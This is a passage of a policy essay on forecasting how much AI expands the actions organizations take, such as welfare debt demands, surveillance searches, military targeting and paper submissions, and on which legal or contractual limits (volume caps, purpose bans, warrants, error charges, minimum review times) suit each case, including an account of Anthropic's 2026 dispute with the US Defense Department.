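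How well this works depends on who is defending. A large email provider can improve its filter for everyone at once, but volunteer maintainers already receive reports of security flaws much faster than they can fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that critical industries find it hard to adopt AI defenses because there are no standard ways to check their quality. People facing a welfare agency or debt collector have had even less help. AI could improve their position, since the review cites a study in which complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. But some recipients will never open the letter, so they won't know they have anything to appeal and won't use AI to do it.

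Demand can also run out. American forces had struck most of their designated targets in Iran within months, and attackers use only a small share of newly published software flaws. Political manipulation may have a similar limit. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, so making the text free would save a propagandist very little. According to the review, only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. But volume may rise a lot before demand runs out, and an organization that has used up its good cases can lower its standards, as some Israeli units did.

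The hardest objection to answer is that past use under one set of rules may not predict use under another. Israel loosened its limits on civilian deaths at the start of the 2023 war, so the jump in strikes is a poor guide to how the same software would be used under stricter orders. The objection applies equally to forecasts of little growth. An agency that has shown restraint for 20 years may have been short of staff, bound by law or uninterested, and a forecaster can't tell which from its record alone. Forecasters can at least estimate use separately under the present rules and under looser ones, and say how likely a change seems.

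### How to estimate future use

These objections don't justify assuming by default that the number of attempts will stay at its old level. That assumption is also a forecast, and it would have been badly wrong for several of the organizations examined so far. A better estimate can start with the actions an organization hasn't taken for lack of staff, which may appear in its records as unreviewed cases, refused requests or unwatched video. For example, internal emails in Australia recorded 866,857 unreviewed income discrepancies before the online system existed.

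A short trial may be the best way to find new uses that don't show up in a backlog, such as license plate searches prompted by noise complaints. An agency could give a few offices unlimited access to the tool for three months and record what staff use it for and how often.

The forecaster then has to find out who pays for errors, because that affects how many cases the organization will pursue. The hypothetical agency has 100,000 possible cases, with values falling evenly from $1,000 to nothing. If a software check costs $2, the agency will check 99,800 people. If a fifth of the checks produce a false demand and the agency has to pay $2,000 in compensation for each false demand, the average check costs it $402, and it stops at 59,800. If the victims bear the cost instead, the estimate should stay near the top of the range.

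The next bottleneck may stop growth earlier. For example, a forecast of patched security flaws based on the number Anthropic reported to maintainers would have been more than six times the actual number. A forecaster needs to know how many cases the limiting stage can handle in a year, and whether managers could get around the limit by hiring, shortening human review or accepting weaker proof.

These estimates should produce a range. For Australia's welfare debts, someone working in 2015 could have forecast between 16,000 and 471,000 debts a year. The low figure applies if officers still had to obtain real pay records, because they would remain the bottleneck and handle about 20,000 cases a year. The high figure applies if the department dropped that requirement. It could then handle about 589,000 cases a year by processing the roughly 300,000 new discrepancies each year and clearing the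 backlog over three years. Both figures are about a fifth lower than the number of cases because about a fifth of investigations had found no debt.

The Federal Court's count works out to about 100,000 people a year with unlawful debts, which is within the range. When the top of a range is many times the bottom, the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together) is a more reasonable middle estimate than the ordinary average. Here it is about 87,000. This is close to the court's figure partly by luck, since the court counted people rather than debts and left out lawful debts. It is also easy to choose good assumptions in hindsight. But even the wide range would have been useful in 2015, because it showed that the rule about pay records could change the number of debts almost thirtyfold.

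The same method gives a rough range for the cyberattacks in the first example. If people still do a tenth of the work, attempts could rise tenfold. If the criminals are already limited by something else, such as finding ways to move stolen money, attempts might not rise at all. If the success rate stays the same or doubles, harm could range from unchanged to 20 times as high. A company could publish such a range and its assumptions about attempts before releasing a model, then compare the range with the number of attacks a year later and correct its next forecast.

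## Limits on volume, purpose and review

When AI removes a labor bottleneck, lawmakers can replace it with a deliberate limit. They can cap the number of actions, ban some purposes, require permission for each case, charge organizations for mistakes or require a person to review every decision. Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts. Such limits led to a long dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026.

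### Volume caps

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced a volume cap on October 1, 2026. Each person may now submit two new papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions rose anyway. Times Higher Education reported a total of 42,152 for October, about 4 percent more than in September and a record at the time.

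One month is weak evidence, because October is often busy and the total might have been higher without the cap. But a cap per person can easily fail to limit the total. Suppose 28,000 people submit one paper each and 2,000 submit six each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two cuts the second group's papers from 12,000 to 4,000 and the total to 32,000. If 8,000 newcomers then submit one paper each, the total returns to 40,000. AI makes this more likely, because it helps people who would never have written a paper without it.

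Coauthors can also take turns submitting. arXiv could prevent this by counting a paper against every author's limit, but then a student might be unable to post a paper because a prolific professor who coauthored it had already reached the monthly limit. The seven-call rule for debt collectors has a similar gap, since it limits calls about each debt but not the number of debts.

A cap on the total would hold no matter how many people applied, but somebody would have to choose among the applicants, which takes labor. arXiv avoids that work for review articles and position papers in computer science. According to The Decoder, it tightened its policy on these papers and now relies on outside peer review to filter them. This shifts the work to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are often unpaid.

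Caps work best when the organization chooses its own cases and wants to use its allowance well. A police department limited to 100 license plate searches a month would probably save them for serious crimes and stop using them to find noisy cars. Someone outside the organization also has to set the cap. Israel's high command set its own daily limit on the number of civilians that strikes could endanger, and removed it after two days.

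### Bans on a purpose

The European Union's AI Act has banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. National law has to permit the use, and a court or independent authority has to approve it. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

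Such a ban doesn't weaken as the technology gets cheaper. A European police force can't use live face recognition to find someone who made a rude gesture, even if the search costs nothing. But the exceptions limit the reasons for a search more than the number of people it affects. To find one missing child in a station, the software has to examine every face that passes. If 100,000 people walk by and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000, it will flag 100 of them.

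The ban also covers only "real-time" use. Police can record the crowd and search the footage later, and the Act's rules for that are looser and don't yet apply. The Act doesn't cover military or national security uses. And a ban on a purpose is hard to enforce if officers don't have to state their purpose clearly, as the vague reasons in the American license plate logs show.

### Permission for each case

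To get a warrant, an officer must explain to a judge why there is good reason for a search before carrying it out. This requirement protects people who will never learn that the police searched their records and so can't complain afterward. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold cost test is one proposal for deciding which new techniques should require a warrant.

The protection a warrant requirement offers depends on how carefully judges read the applications. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley studied electronic warrant applications in Utah. Judges eventually approved more than 98 percent of them. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened and approved one in ten applications within a minute. The approval rate may be high partly because officers don't apply when their case is weak, but three minutes is still very little time to find a mistake in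 an application.

AI could weaken this limit further by writing the applications. If an application that used to take an officer two hours takes five minutes, the officer can file 24 times as many in the same time, and judges become the next bottleneck. A single warrant can also cover many people, as the one for phone records in *Chatrie* did.

### Charges for actions and errors

A government can also make each action more expensive. With a fee of $400 per check, for example, the hypothetical agency would make 59,800 checks instead of 99,800.

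If a fifth of checks produce a false demand, compensation of $2,000 for each one has the same effect as a flat fee of $400 per check. Unlike the flat fee, compensation gives the agency a reason to make fewer mistakes. If it halves its error rate, the average charge falls to $200 per check.

Charging for errors works only if someone detects them. If one victim in 20 claims the $2,000, the charge adds only $20 to the cost of each check, and the agency checks 97,800 people. The clear way to seek review that the Australian royal commission called for would therefore affect the number of checks as well as their fairness. The compensation also has to come from the budget of the managers who decide how many letters to send. If the treasury pays it years later, those managers may ignore it.

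arXiv charges for errors in a different currency. It bans authors who submit bad AI-generated content, such as papers with invented references. Critics quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) support the aim but doubt that arXiv's staff can enforce the policy on so many papers. A ban would deter a researcher with a career to protect more than someone who can return under another name.

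Fees are also hard to set. A fee of $948 would hold the hypothetical agency to its old 5,000 checks, but at $800 it would make 19,800, almost four times as many. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) favors a cap when harm rises steeply with volume, because a cap at least fixes the number of actions. It favors a fee when the harm per action is fairly steady and the regulator knows little about which actions are worth taking.

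### How much time a reviewer has

Ten reviewers working eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes between them. That gives them 96 minutes per decision if they make 50 a day, but only 58 seconds if they make 5,000 and take no breaks. A rule that requires only that a person approve each decision allows both, as well as the 20-second checks that one Israeli officer described.

Reviewers often go along with a machine even when they have the skill to correct it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 percent of the time, and the most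 experienced 46 percent.

Reviewers did better in a study of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova. A technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary has much less information to check it against, however long the review lasts.

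If reviewers overrule few of a machine's decisions, the machine may be good or nobody may be checking it. If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers overrule 2 percent of its decisions, they are missing at least four-fifths of its errors. An organization may not know the error rate, but it could still test how many mistakes its reviewers catch by planting known ones among the real cases. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine.

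A minimum review time would effectively cap volume. If each decision required 15 minutes of review, ten reviewers could make at most 320 decisions in an eight-hour day, and an organization that wanted to make 5,000 would need 157 reviewers. The rule would deliberately restore the labor bottleneck, but at a level the legislature had chosen.

It is less certain that the extra minutes would produce better decisions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, such as making them wait for it or decide for themselves first. Together, these methods reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People disliked the methods that helped most, so managers would probably face pressure to drop them. A reviewer can also open a file and let the time pass without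 reading it. The minimum time would still limit the number of decisions, but the organization would need the planted mistakes to find out whether reviewers were reading the files.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

AI suppliers' terms usually forbid some uses of their models. Anthropic's terms for the US Defense Department were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the department used Claude.

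In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the last two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defense contracts, or use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

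The department said it didn't want either of the uses Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to a company setting the terms, and said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that officials also argued, more practically, that both prohibited uses had many gray areas and that settling individual cases with a private company was unworkable.

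Anthropic's chief executive refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved, though he thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defense. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

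The two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If it means illegal spying, the department's promise to obey the law covers it. But Amodei worried about surveillance that is legal partly because it used to take too much labor to do to everyone, and a promise to obey the law does not protect against that. The department had a fair point about gray areas, though. A contract that bans "mass" surveillance needs some way to decide whether monitoring 1,000 people counts, and neither side publicly gave a number.

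Anthropic and the department also disagreed about how much control the company might exert over the department's use of Claude. Emil Michael, who led the department's negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, or that the company could access or shut down a model once the department had it.

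On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

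Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation defines risk more broadly and, in the majority's view, doesn't require a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

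On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. For now, the second designation remains in force.

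### What a supplier's terms can limit

A supplier can set a limit much faster than a legislature can, and it may know better than its customer where a model fails. But the customer can switch suppliers. Semafor reported that OpenAI had already agreed to "all lawful uses" on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Switching takes longer when there are few alternatives. Until shortly before the designation, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

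Anthropic's two limits also would have done little to restrain the growth in targeting. Its statement defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely. An officer who spends 58 seconds on each target is still in the loop, so a military could increase the number of targets a hundredfold without violating that limit.

Some critics object to any private limit on a government. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer argues that people accountable to voters, not profit-seeking companies, should define the terms of war. This is a good reason to prefer limits set by law, but a weaker reason to make a company sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, as long as the government can buy from someone else. The Senate's draft defense bill would have put similar limits into law, requiring human judgment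 in the use of lethal force and banning the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

### Keeping some inefficiency on purpose

All these limits make an organization less efficient. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti, Nelson and Shay, 2015) defends that inefficiency, arguing that legislators wrote many laws assuming police would miss most violations and forgive others. Software that enforces such a law every time makes it much harsher than anyone intended. People can consider the circumstances, and their slowness protects the public from perfect enforcement.

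Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one violation in 100. A driver who speeds 500 times a year pays about $1,000. If cameras caught every violation, the same driver would owe $100,000 under the same law. Even a numerical rule leaves someone to decide how strictly to apply it. In an earlier experiment, the same four researchers gave 52 programmers data from one real commute and asked them to write software that issued speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

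Scarce labor doesn't distribute leniency fairly. Pierson and colleagues (2020) analyzed about 100 million American traffic stops and found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers can't easily see a driver's race, which suggests bias in whom officers stop. Scarce labor can also favor the rich, because their tax returns are the most expensive to audit. And it leaves victims without help. A detective with no time to watch video won't find a stolen bicycle, and a labor inspector with too many cases may never reach an employer who underpays hundreds of people.

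These objections are strong enough to rule out deliberate inefficiency as a general policy. A legislature that expects every speeding driver to get a ticket should lower the fine, which would be fairer than catching one driver in 100. But agencies can buy software faster than legislatures revise old laws, so it makes sense to keep requiring a person's decision until the penalties have changed. An agency could also restrict automation only when it is used to punish people. The same income records that Australia used to demand repayments could help find people who were receiving too little.

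### Which limit suits which problem

Charging organizations for their errors suits high-volume decisions whose mistakes come to light later, such as welfare debts and automated calls. People can't claim compensation for a search they never hear about, so requiring permission in advance works better for secret surveillance, provided that judges have enough time to consider each request and refuse it if necessary.

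Some uses of AI are harmful even when the system makes no mistakes. If police use it to correctly identify everyone at a peaceful protest, neither compensation for errors nor more careful review will help. Banning that purpose addresses the harm directly, and it is safer to put the ban in a clear law than in a supplier's contract.

Caps suit cases where many senders compete for a few people's time, as with research papers and reports of security flaws. The people who receive the work should set the cap, because they know how much they can handle. A software maintainer who can fix 30 flaws a week could accept 30 reports a week and ask senders to put the most dangerous flaws first.

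Military strikes need a limit that applies beforehand, since money can't undo a death. A minimum review time is promising for targets prepared before a war, when a delay does little harm. It would have to be shorter for a rocket launcher that is about to fire. Commanders would be tempted to call every target urgent, so an outside body would have to check how often they used the shorter time.
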